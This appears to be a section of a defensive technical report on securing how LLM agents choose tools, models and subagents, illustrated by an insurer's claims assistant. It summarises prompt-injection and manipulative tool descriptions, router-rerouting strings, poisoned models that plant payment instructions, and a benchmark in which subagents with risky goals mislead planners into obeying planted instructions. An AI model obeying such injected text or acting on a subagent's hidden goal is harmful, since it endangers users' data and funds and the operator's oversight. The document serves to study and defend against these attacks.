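Most of the experiments used tools (programs or online services that a language model can call) instead of specialist models. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) tested instructions embedded in tool descriptions on eight language models and four retrievers, the search programs that draw up the candidate list. The researchers tuned the malicious descriptions on a separate model, without access to the target. A description tuned on Llama-3.3-70B succeeded in 96.43% of trials with GPT-4o on one benchmark, where the malicious tools reached the candidate list every time. StruQ and SecAlign, two defences intended to stop models from obeying commands hidden in data, failed to prevent the attack. One version still succeeded 99.71% of the time against StruQ.

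*Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses no embedded instructions. The researchers simulated AI agents in ten settings, including finance and healthcare. They gave each agent a made-up user profile with 11 kinds of personal information and told it not to disclose that information. They then added a malicious tool and tuned its name, description and input fields by trial and error.

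When the attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools, the four language models tested called the malicious tool in 81.4% to 95.6% of cases, and nearly always supplied the requested personal details when they did. When the attacker lacked that knowledge, the success rate ranged from 23.1% with GPT-4o-mini to 83.1% with Gemma-3 27B.

Much of this success did not depend on tuning. Descriptions that a language model wrote without the repeated trials succeeded in 72.4% to 90.4% of cases when the attacker knew the setting. The main results also don't include the same tool with a plain description, so they don't measure how much difference the wording made.

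Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured that difference in *ToolTweak*. They took ten tasks, such as weather forecasting, and found five real services for each. They wrote 100 requests per task and shuffled the order of the services to cancel out any position preference. With the original descriptions, each service was chosen about 20% of the time on average, as expected with five options. The researchers then revised one service's name and description for up to ten rounds, using its share of the choices as feedback.

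They also tried adding the same four sentences to the end of a service's description, whatever the service did. The sentences mostly praised the service and claimed it was trusted, and they recommended using it whenever possible. The table shows how often the promoted service was chosen. For the last two columns, the planner first rewrote every description in neutral language.

| Planner | Original | Tuned | Fixed praise | Tuned, then rewritten | Fixed praise, then rewritten |
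|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 48.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% | 63.3% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% | 27.2% | 20.4% |

The four stock sentences beat the tuned wording with five of the six planners, even though the tuned figures come from the best of several rounds. A developer can therefore gain a large advantage without any technical skill. The tuned wording kept more of its effect after neutral rewriting, probably because more of its bias was in statements that sounded factual.

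Tuned wording can also be very hard to spot. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, tuned descriptions both to win and to read naturally. The tuned descriptions won 83.23% of the time on average, and up to 92.13% with GPT-5, which the researchers had not used for tuning. An earlier method based on advertising techniques reached at most 51.06%. Malware detectors for tools caught no more than 4.25% of the tuned descriptions, and people could not tell them from honest ones. The default rewriting model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so an attacker would need little computing power.

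### Praise, facts and position

A tuned description may win because it is more informative. To separate this effect from others, Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, wrote pairs of tool listings that differed in only one respect. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to choose one tool from each pair. Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis in advance.

Adding superlatives, popularity claims, endorsements and promises of good results all at once to a tool's description raised the tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as a single superlative.

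Position mattered even more. When the two listings were identical, the one shown first was chosen roughly 86% of the time, a lead of about 72 points. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second position in an earlier exploratory study, so an operator can't correct for this by always putting the best model in the same place.

Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise its listing contained. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the job, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. These errors were most common when the planner had to convert units or when the shortfall was small. If the insurer's planner behaves the same way, it will probably not send a Portuguese letter to an English-only model, but it might send a 40-minute call to a model that accepts only five minutes of audio.

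Wang treats these results as provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases. The results also cover only two small models, although all five models in the exploratory study favoured sales language to some degree.

Some selectors are harder to sway. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested two versions of a small model that picks one option from a list. When a command to choose a particular option was added, the two versions chose that option only 2.0% and 1.5% of the time. They more often chose an extra option that copied the right option's description under a new name, at 18.7% and 11.6%. Persuasive wording is less of a risk for an operator that uses such a selector, but the operator also can't rely on the selector to follow a description of when an option is suitable.

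### What carries over to models

A planner reads a model's description much as it reads a tool's, so an author could probably use the same methods on a hub. Smirnova and colleagues found that a planner switched captioning models once they removed likes and downloads, which also suggests that small details in a model's description can decide the choice.

The size of the effect may be different for models on a hub. Sneh and colleagues used services that did the same job, so the planner had few good reasons to choose one over another. Models on a hub differ more in quality, and a planner's training data may already cover the famous ones. The most capable planners in these results are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the leading models of late 2026 may be harder to influence.

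An attacker's model also has to reach the candidate list. HuggingGPT ranked models by downloads, so clever wording alone would not have been enough to get a model listed. If the system finds candidates by searching their descriptions, the wording can help a model get on the list and then be chosen. In the insurer's closed catalogue, staff must first review a model, and they can refuse it or delete the sales language.

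Models are riskier than tools in one respect. Mo and colleagues' malicious tool had to request personal details, and an alert planner could have refused to supply them. A transcription model needs the recording to do its job, so a planner that picks a malicious one has no later chance to protect the claimant.

### Manipulated agent cards

The agent cards that advertise remote agents combine technical fields with free text. For *We Have All the Cards* (2026), Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales checked 36.1 million internet domains for cards in the Agent2Agent format to find out what they contain. They found 310 cards, about one per 116,000 domains.

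Two people independently read all the cards and agreed on 96.8% of them. After they discussed the rest, their final count was 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent and stated, among ordinary marketing claims, that the agent should be the top recommendation in its field. The readers judged only the text, so an agent with a benign card could still behave badly.

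The researchers drew up a list of ten kinds of manipulation:

| Aim | Kinds of manipulation |
|---|---|
| Influence a decision | Instructions to the planner; exaggerated or unsupported claims; instructions to an automated checker |
| Misstate what the agent does | False skills; skills that are harmless singly but dangerous together; skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose |
| Avoid detection | Disguised characters; harmless text that buries the harmful part; misleading web addresses; missing or contradictory fields |

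The SecCard checker first confirms that a card has the required fields. It then applies fixed rules to look for warning signs such as invisible characters, superlatives and suspicious addresses. Finally, a language model classifies the card as benign, suspicious or malicious. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that deceives it can only make it return a wrong verdict.

To test the judge, the researchers took 60 benign cards and made ten altered copies of each, one for each kind of manipulation. As the judge, GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the manipulated cards (its recall) and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the originals. The researchers also generated 260 artificial bad cards and tested nine judges on them, with recall ranging from 25.8% to 92.3%. The table compares six of these judges on the artificial cards and on the 310 real ones.

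| Judge | Real suspicious or malicious cards caught (of 28) | Real benign cards flagged (of 282) | Artificial bad cards caught (of 260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 81.9% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 46.5% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 25.8% |

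The two recall columns use different standards. On the artificial cards, a judge that called a malicious card "suspicious" got no credit for it. An operator that sends both kinds of alarm to a person would catch more malicious cards than the last column shows. The stricter standard doesn't fully explain Mistral Nemo's poor result, since the model caught only 27.1% of the artificial cards for which either verdict counted.

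### How many alarms are right

Even a good checker raises mostly false alarms when bad cards are rare. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 cards, of which 10 are bad, and the checker performs as GPT-5.5 did on the altered cards:

- Correct alarms: 10 × 0.970 ≈ 10
- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.017 ≈ 170

That makes about 180 alarms, of which about 10, or 5%, are right.

The false-alarm rate in this calculation is very uncertain, because the 1.7% comes from one false alarm among 60 cards. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. On the 282 real benign cards, the same judge's rate was 5.0%, which would produce about 500 false alarms. At that rate, and with the judge's 89.3% recall on real cards, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

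The result also depends on what the operator counts as bad. Of the 310 real cards, 9% were suspicious or malicious, and 64.1% of GPT-5.5's alarms were correct. An operator screening out exaggeration will therefore find plenty of it, but one looking only for deliberate attacks will mostly find honest cards.

The alarms can still save a lot of work. If a person needs ten minutes to read a card, reviewing the 180 flagged cards takes 30 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000. An operator with many similar agents to choose from could instead reject every flagged card automatically. This would exclude 1.7% to 5% of the honest agents, which may be acceptable if nobody treats a rejection as proof of wrongdoing.

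The Agent2Agent format lets publishers sign their cards, but a signed card can still contain false claims. An attacker who breaks into an honest company's site can replace a card the operator has already approved. The insurer should therefore pin approved cards, as it does model files, and review any change.

### Comparing the defences

Warning the planner is the simplest defence, but it does little. In Mo and colleagues' tests, a rule to reject suspicious tools reduced the attack's success by at most 6.6 points when the attacker knew the setting, and by up to 22.3 points when the attacker was less informed. Wang found that a warning about commercial partners clearly changed the choices of only one model in five.

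Filtering out strange text doesn't work well either. Sneh and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. Their tuned descriptions had slightly lower perplexity on average than the human-written ones, and the two sets of scores overlapped almost completely. The tuned descriptions were longer, so a filter that also used length might catch some of them, at least until attackers wrote shorter ones.

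Changing what the planner sees is more promising, although every change removes something useful too.

| Defence | What it removes | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite descriptions in a fixed form | Instructions and much of the persuasive wording | Details that don't fit the form |
| Strip praise and popularity figures | Boasts, likes and download counts | Weak evidence that a model works |
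| Hide names | Names chosen to impress | What the planner already knows about a model |
| Randomise the order | Any lasting advantage from position | The same choice every time for the same request |
| Let only measured scores decide | Any influence from wording | Immediate use of new, untested models |

*Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) proposes rewriting descriptions in a fixed form with fields for purpose, supported tasks, inputs, outputs, main capabilities and limits. It acknowledges that a false claim can survive the rewriting and that an aggressive rewrite can erase real differences. For harbour/phone-calls, a form with a single accuracy field would lose the breakdown by accent and line quality.

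Wang tested structured fields on the tools with numerical limits. When the weaker tool's listing included praise, nano chose the right tool 49% of the time with ordinary prose, 75% with fields alongside the sales text, and 88% with fields alone. For mini, adding the fields made no clear difference, but removing the sales text raised accuracy by 13.1 points.

If a language model rewrites the descriptions, a description's author can try to influence that model too. The operator should give the rewriting model one description at a time and no tools, and accept only short values in the expected fields. An attacker can also tune a description to keep its advantage after rewriting. When Sneh and colleagues did this, the promoted service's share of selections with DeepSeek rose from 48.6% to 59.7%. Their rewriting left the services' names unchanged, which may explain some of the remaining advantage.

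For tools, an operator can avoid using the description written by the tool's author. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) describes a system that writes a new description from the tool's code. In a test on seven known attacks, none of the new descriptions contained the original's malicious instructions or misleading terms. This works less well for specialist models, because their weights can't be read like a program. The nearest equivalent is to describe a model by how it performed in the operator's own tests.

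Popularity is weak evidence of quality, but it is better than none. An operator with no test results of its own may therefore want to use download counts to choose which models to list in the catalogue, and then hide the counts from the planner.

Once likes and downloads were removed, the planner in Smirnova and colleagues' study relied on names instead. Replacing the names with codes prevents this, but the codes must not suggest a ranking. When Sneh and colleagues gave two identical tools names ending in 1 and 2, Qwen2.5-7B chose the one ending in 1 in 72.6% of trials, so random letters are safer. The operator also needs to keep a private list of which code stands for which model, so that an auditor can trace the choice.

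Randomising the order of the options spreads the advantage of a good position among them, but it doesn't improve any single choice. It also doesn't reduce the effect of praise. In Wang's study, nano still chose a heavily praised tool 98% of the time when that tool was in the less favoured second position. The operator should record the order each time, because nobody can replay a routing decision without it.

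**Letting measured scores decide.** Suppose the insurer has tested all four transcription models on 200 calls and recorded their limits:

| Code | Model (hidden from the planner) | Language | Longest recording | Calls transcribed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kf | voxline/english-large | English | 2 hours | 158 |
| tq | openear/multi-base | 60 languages | 30 minutes | 131 |
| bz | talkscribe/pro-v3 | English | 5 minutes | 149 |
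| mw | harbour/phone-calls | English | 1 hour | 176 |

For a 40-minute call in English, ordinary software can rule out tq and bz because of their limits, then choose mw for its higher score. The planner only has to identify the subtask as transcription. It doesn't need to see the table, so neither an author's wording nor the order of the rows can affect the choice.

This is the strongest of the five defences, but it gives attackers a reason to target the scores. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) examines how attackers could use public rankings to spread poisoned models. Its examples include a poisoned text model that inserts links to a phishing site. The insurer should use scores from its own private test and also run the poisoning checks.

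A general-purpose assistant can't test every model it might need. It could use test scores to choose between models where it has them, and otherwise show the planner rewritten descriptions in shuffled order. It should also restrict what data the planner may send to untested models.

### Requests worded to mislead a router

A trained router chooses based on the request, not on models' descriptions, so whoever writes the request can manipulate the choice. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, studied routers that choose between a cheap model and a more expensive one. They searched for short strings of text that would make any request look difficult. Across four open routers and three benchmarks, these strings raised the expensive model's share of requests from 43–81% to 88–100%. Telling the router to treat the request as complex did not work well.

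An attacker could use these strings to run up the operator's bill or get better answers than they paid for. Many are gibberish, but Shafran and colleagues also produced natural-looking ones that a perplexity filter would miss. They suggest watching for users whose requests go to the expensive model unusually often.

The same trick can push requests towards a weaker model. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that this was usually harder, but one router was very vulnerable. An added string made that router divert 92.4% of the harmful requests it would otherwise have sent to the stronger model. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 42.8% to 73.4%, because the weaker model refused fewer of them.

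The researchers' defence, also called RerouteGuard, is a small model that compares each new request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons look wrong. It detected over 99% of the known attacks and blocked fewer than 2.5% of normal requests on average, taking about 0.009 seconds per request. When the researchers designed attacks to evade it, up to 32% succeeded.

If the insurer used a trained router, a dishonest garage could hide such a string in its letter. The insurer can prevent this by withholding the letter's text from the router. The insurer's software needs only the subtask type, the language and the letter's length to choose a translation model.

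## Limiting what a chosen model can do and how far its answer is trusted

Screening, testing and careful selection will all miss some bad models, so the insurer should assume that its planner will sometimes choose one. If harbour/phone-calls has a hidden backdoor, the damage depends on what it can access while it runs and how the insurer uses the model's transcripts.

The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. Android phones apply it by letting each app read and write its own folder but not the whole file system. AI agents rarely work this way. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent can typically use every tool connected to it, whether or not the current task needs them.

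### Running the model without a network

A transcription model needs only its own files, one recording and somewhere to write the transcript, so the insurer can run it in a container that has no network connection, cannot change the model files and has limits on memory and time. Ordinary software puts the recording in and takes the transcript out. It then deletes the container and starts a new one for the next call, so nothing from one claim remains for the next. The insurer isolated the model during screening and has to keep isolating it in daily use, because a short test can miss harmful code.

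Without network access, a malicious model can hold the claimant's recording but cannot send it to anyone. The danger is greatest when a single process can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages out. *Sandlock* (2026) therefore proposes splitting a task into stages, with no network access for any stage that sees untrusted content. In the claims assistant, the model that reads the garage's letter would have no network access, and the software that emails the garage would never receive the letter's text.

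### What a remote endpoint learns from a call

The insurer can't isolate a model that runs on somebody else's machines. If it sends a claimant's call to a remote transcription service, the service receives the claimant's voice and words, the time of the request, the insurer's account and perhaps a file name such as "Silva_claim_20418.wav". Over a year, the service could work out how many claims the insurer handles and when that number rises.

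A routing service between the insurer and the provider would see the same things. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that such a service ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it can read the whole exchange. The customer can't tell whether the answer is the provider's or a substitute.

Outsiders may also learn what a customer sends to a model or what it replies. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of language models offered as services. One audit of 17 providers in late 2024 found that seven shared a store of recent prompts among their customers, so one customer could test guesses about another's prompt by timing the replies. Another study reconstructed 29% of chatbots' replies from the sizes of encrypted data packets. These leaks involved text, so they matter more for the insurer's translations than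 for its recordings.

Cryptography and special hardware can protect the customer against the provider, but the customer can't set them up alone. Of the 50 defences Zhou and colleagues examined, 20 work without the provider's help, and none of those 20 uses either one. Processors that shield data from whoever runs the machine slowed most language-model requests by less than 7%, so the insurer could reasonably ask for them in a contract. A cryptographic method that splits the work so no single machine can read the data took about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-weight model, which is far too slow.

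The insurer's main protection is to send less.

| Subtask | What the model needs | What the insurer can remove first |
|---|---|---|
| Read damage photos | The damaged part of the car | Number plate, faces, location stored in the file |
| Transcribe the call | The recording | Caller's number, claim number, file name |
| Translate the letter | The text about the damage | Names, addresses and bank details |

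In the letter, software can replace each name with a placeholder and put the name back after translation. A recording is harder to clean, because the software would need a transcript to find where the caller gives an address. The insurer should therefore transcribe calls on its own machines and consider remote models only for photos and letters. Ordinary software should prepare each request, since a planner that writes its own might include the whole claim file.

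### Keeping credentials away from models

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 third-party routing services for language models, 28 bought from online shops and 400 collected free from public communities. Nine inserted malicious code into the traffic. Seventeen touched cloud access keys that the researchers had planted as bait, and one used a planted key to steal cryptocurrency. Established companies are probably more honest than these sellers, but any of them could also misuse a password that passes through its systems.

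No specialist model in the claims assistant needs a password. The insurer's software can fetch the recording from the claims database with its own key and pass on only the audio. If a remote service requires a link instead of a file, the link should open only that file and expire within minutes. The key for making payments should stay in a separate program that neither the planner nor any specialist model can call.

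### Accepting answers only in a fixed form

A model without network access or passwords can still do harm through its answer. Krčo and colleagues' poisoned speech models inserted an instruction to transfer $5,000 into their transcripts, and AI agents often obeyed it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends designing the system so that once a language model has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action.

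One way to limit a chosen model is to restrict the kinds of answer it can return. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a design in which a model that reads untrusted text can pass on values such as whole numbers and true-or-false answers, but never free text. These values can't contain a command, though they can still be wrong. The insurer's photo model could return one panel from a fixed list and a severity from 1 to 5, and the software would reject anything else.

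The form also needs a way to report failure. *SPA* (2026) tells a model to return an explicit failure value, if the form has one, when it can't complete its task from the material supplied. Without a "cannot tell" option, a photo model given a blurred picture would have to name a panel anyway.

Transcripts and translations have to be free text. For these, the insurer can use an arrangement that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the dual LLM pattern, in which the planner never sees the text:

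1. The planner writes its plan before any outside text arrives.
2. The transcription model returns a transcript. Ordinary software stores it as TEXT1 and gives the planner only that label.
3. The planner asks another language model, which has no tools, to read TEXT1 and answer a set question, such as whether the caller said the front door was damaged. The only possible answers are "yes", "no" and "unclear".
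4. The software checks the answer's form and passes it to the planner. If the claims handler wants to read the transcript, the software puts it straight on the handler's screen.

An instruction hidden in the transcript can still mislead the model that reads it, but that model can't transfer money. Each document should go to a fresh copy of the reading model, so that a malicious letter can't affect how the system reads the call. The handler's screen should show only plain text, because a link in a document can leak private data.

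This arrangement doesn't guarantee that the answers are true. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that untrusted content can still affect a fixed plan through the values it supplies. If the transcription model drops the word "not", the form will record "yes" for the question about the door, and the software will accept it.

A model without tools can also leak data through its answer. In an example from the same work, the model reads someone's private notes together with an outsider's email, and the plan then sends the model's reply to the outsider. If the claims assistant drafts replies to garages, the drafting model should see the garage's letter but not the claimant's file.

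The insurer also loses some flexibility. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a plan written in advance can't use information that turns up later, unless the system allows replanning or limited feedback. If the garage's letter mentions a second damaged car, the plan will have no step for it. The insurer could add the question "Does the letter raise anything else?" to the form and send every "yes" to a handler.

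### TrustFork: when helpers disagree

A well-formed answer can be false, so an operator may want other models to check it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., September 2026) introduced TrustFork, a benchmark that tests what planners do when their helpers disagree.

Each task is an ordinary request with a hidden danger. For example, a user asks for more disk space, and the installed cleaning program deletes more than it should. The planner can't change any files itself, so it has to assign the work to some of its four subagents. Three of them serve the user, and the fourth has been given a risky goal, which is to ignore the danger, carry out the attack or gain control of the work.

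The researchers built 63 versions of each of 30 scenarios, making 1,890 tasks. The versions differ in the risky goal, the labels the planner sees on the subagents, and how many subagents it must consult (at least one, exactly two or all four). They ran every task on 16 systems built from eight planners and three harnesses (the software that runs a planner and carries messages between it and its subagents). Of 30,240 runs, 27,826 were valid.

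When another subagent contradicted the risky answer, the planner still acted on that answer in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48.0% to 100.0% across systems. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the strongest planners tested, did so in 48.6% of such cases under the OpenCode harness and 55.4% under the Pi harness.

The 72.0% covers only runs in which the planner received evidence against the risky answer, and in many runs it received none. With OpenCode, nothing contradicted any subagent's answer in 73.2% of tasks when the planner could choose how many to consult, and in 48.8% when it had to consult all four. A separate count of failure types lists 760 runs (2.7% of all valid runs) in which a subagent kept control after a contradiction. The 72.0% is also a simple average over the 16 systems, so a system with few contradicted runs counts as much as one with many.

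Acting on a risky answer did not always cause harm. A language model scored the harm at the end of each run from 0 to 100. Under OpenCode, Kimi-K3 acted on 92.0% of the contradicted answers but had the lowest average harm, 12.6, compared with 20.5 for GPT-5.6-Sol. An operator who looked only at the final harm would miss how often a planner ignored a warning.

The researchers also looked at OpenCode tasks in which the planner consulted all four subagents and one recommended something dangerous. A safer answer was available in 84.0% of these tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

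In one run, a user asked for a summary of a web page about AI chips. The page contained a planted instruction to change a phone number in the user's contacts file. One subagent warned about the instruction, but another had already obeyed it. The planner accepted the summary and never checked the contacts file.

When planners consulted all four subagents instead of choosing which ones to consult, more evidence appeared both for and against the risky answer. Among tasks with at least one unsafe answer, evidence for the risky answer appeared in 64.5%, up from 39.0%, and evidence against it in 35.2%, up from 16.2%. Planners adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of tasks, down from 63.8%, but the share of tasks in which the danger spread fell by only five points.

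In some tasks, labels showed whether each subagent belonged to the planner's own model family, and these labels affected which answers the planner received. It obtained the risky answer in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were true and in 74.6% when they were swapped.

Part of that rise may come from differences between the models, which change along with the labels in the examples the researchers print. The seven label settings, three risky goals and three consultation rules already make 63 combinations, so the researchers did not try every label with each of their four groups of models.

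### The three defences tested

Mao and colleagues tested three defences, all with Minimax-M3 as the planner. The first hid the subagents' identities, much as an operator can hide model names during selection. The second kept the identity labels but certified them as genuine. The third required a fresh, read-only check before each action that would change something. They scored each defence on eight kinds of failure under three harnesses, giving 24 scores per defence.

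| Defence | Scores improved (of 24) | Final harm: OpenCode / OpenClaw / Pi | Seconds per task: OpenCode / OpenClaw / Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.6 / 16.7 / 20.6 | 153 / 285 / 132 |
| Hide identities | 20 | 18.1 / 14.4 / 22.1 | 270 / 287 / 160 |
| Certify identities | 11 | 24.1 / 16.9 / 23.4 | 266 / 269 / 139 |
| Check before acting | 14 | 17.3 / 17.7 / 21.6 | 341 / 370 / 187 |

Hiding identities improved the most scores. The planner missed fewer risks under all three harnesses, but final harm rose slightly under two of them. Checking before acting barely changed final harm under OpenCode and raised it slightly under the other two. Neither defence is likely to prevent much damage by itself.

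Certifying identities increased final harm under every harness. The risky subagent was a genuine model with a bad goal, so its certificate was accurate, and the researchers think certification made its label more persuasive. For the same reason, the planner should not treat a valid signature on harbour/phone-calls as evidence that a transcript is correct.

### When a second opinion helps

A second model is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to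 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found shared errors. The forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Choosing a model from a different family may not avoid this problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that errors were not clearly more similar within families than between them.

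The insurer can measure the overlap on its own calls. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure: among the cases where at least one model is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer. In the insurer's test of 200 calls, harbour/phone-calls got 24 wrong and voxline/english-large got 42 wrong. Suppose both were wrong on 12 calls and made the same mistake on 6 of them. The overlap is

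6 / (24 + 42 − 12) = 6/54 ≈ 11%

If the models' errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 5 calls (200 × 0.12 × 0.21). The extra shared failures may come from bad telephone lines. Comparing the transcripts would expose 18 of harbour's 24 errors and miss the 6 that voxline repeats. A person would have to listen to the 48 calls on which the models disagree. The measure covers only ordinary errors, so it doesn't show whether the models share a backdoor.

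The checking model should work from the recording without seeing the first transcript. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. The checking model also needs tight limits on what it can do. In one TrustFork run, a subagent assigned to check another's work read the same poisoned web page and carried out the same planted instruction to delete a file.

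**Disagreement is more useful if it reaches the planner before the first action.** In TrustFork, when all four subagents replied and some evidence contradicted an answer, the danger kept spreading in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% if it came after. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

A subagent's warning can also fail to reach the planner. A safer answer reached the planner in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode but only 20.0% under OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had started every subagent the planner requested. In one run, a subagent began inspecting a suspicious program, but a limit on requests stopped its report from reaching the planner, and another subagent installed the program. The insurer's software should therefore wait for both transcripts and treat a missing one as a disagreement.

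TrustFork's planners had no fixed rule for disagreements, so each had to decide which answer to trust. A majority vote is a poor rule when models share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined the votes of 15 models and got 84.3% of answers right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select that model's answer.

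The insurer can write a simpler rule into ordinary software. If the two transcripts differ on a detail that could affect the claim, the software holds the claim and plays the relevant part of the call to a handler. The planner can't overrule the software.

### Checking everything or only what can't be undone

In TrustFork, requiring a check before every change raised the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds under OpenCode, and by 30% to 42% under the other two harnesses. Just hiding the labels raised the time under OpenCode to 270 seconds, so some of the increase to 341 seconds may have had another cause, such as slower servers.

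An operator can save most of this cost by checking only before steps that it can't undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. The share of irreversible actions is probably higher for an insurer, which pays and refuses claims all day.

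Even at 0.8%, irreversible steps affect many longer jobs. If each call has the same independent chance of being irreversible, the share of 20-call jobs that include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.008)²⁰ ≈ 15%

Suppose the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day, each with one call. In 50 of them, the assistant's findings could lead to a large payment or an accusation of fraud. If the results match the 200-call test, and a handler needs five minutes for each disputed call, the two policies compare as follows:

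| | Check every call | Check only the 50 serious claims |
|---|---|---|
| Extra transcripts a day | 1,000 | 50 |
| Calls sent to a handler | 240 | 12 |
| Handlers' time | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| Wrong transcripts exposed (of about 120) | 90 | 4 or 5 |

The cheaper policy leaves about 115 wrong transcripts a day in claims where the insurer can still correct the result. These errors are acceptable only if claimants can easily complain and somebody reviews their complaints. The insurer should also check the photos and translations behind each serious decision, because an error in a reversible subtask can lead to an irreversible payment.

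Sending data to another company is also irreversible. The insurer can rerun a bad translation, but it can't take back a recording that a remote service has copied. The software should therefore check the contents of every request to a remote model before it leaves the insurer's network.

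## Recording routing decisions and replaying them

Suppose a claimant complains that the insurer refused a claim because of a bad transcript. The insurer has to find out which model produced the transcript, which other models the planner could have picked, and why it picked this one. It can do this only if its software recorded the decision in enough detail for an auditor to replay it.

The disputed call dates from the assistant's first weeks, when the insurer had no test scores for its transcription models. The planner had only the models' descriptions to go on, and it chose talkscribe/pro-v3, which is described as providing the most accurate transcription available.

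### What to record

Many systems log the time of each model call and whether it succeeded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an entry such as "selected tool A" omits the alternatives, constraints and evidence available at the time. Call logs can also omit who delegated the work. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) treats logging handoffs between agents as separate from logging model and tool calls, which does not capture them.

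*Brain API* (2026) describes a small test of what a fuller record adds. The researchers built a rule-based program that chooses between options and records all of them. They compared its records with the log of a standard checker, which sees one proposal at a time and accepts or rejects it. For each of ten decisions, they tried to answer six questions an auditor might ask. They could answer all six from the full record. From the log, they could answer only whether the checker accepted the request and, if not, why. An auditor could not use the log to see what other options were available or to work out the decision again.

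The comparison favours the full record, since the checker never saw the alternatives. But a log of calls has the same gap when a planner has chosen from a list. For the disputed call, the insurer needs a record like this:

| Field | Entry for this decision |
|---|---|
| Subtask | Transcribe a four-minute call in English; subtask 1 of the plan for a named handler's request |
| Candidate list | Four models in the order shown, and the rule that excluded all others |
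| Descriptions | The exact text the planner read about each model, including likes, downloads and input formats |
| Versions | The pinned commit hash of each model |
| Planner | Dated release, full prompt, temperature (a setting for randomness) and any random seed |
| Choice | talkscribe/pro-v3, with the planner's whole reply and stated reason |
| Data sent | Hash of the recording, where it went and what the software removed first |
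| Output | Hash of the transcript and its location in the claim file |
| Use | Who or what received the transcript, and the resulting decision on the claim |
| Record format | Version number of this list of fields |

The last field matters because a blank entry could mean that the event didn't happen, that the software failed to record it, or that an older format didn't include that entry.

Recording a model's whole reply matters because software can misread it. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a program recorded a default answer whenever it could not find a valid decision in a model's reply, and the records did not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. The logs also lacked many of the inputs and results needed for a fuller replay.

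The insurer has no standard format to adopt. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) found more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions, but none that connected all the layers of infrastructure involved. Whatever format the insurer uses, ordinary software should write the record, because a planner could misreport its own actions.

### Measuring how complete the records are

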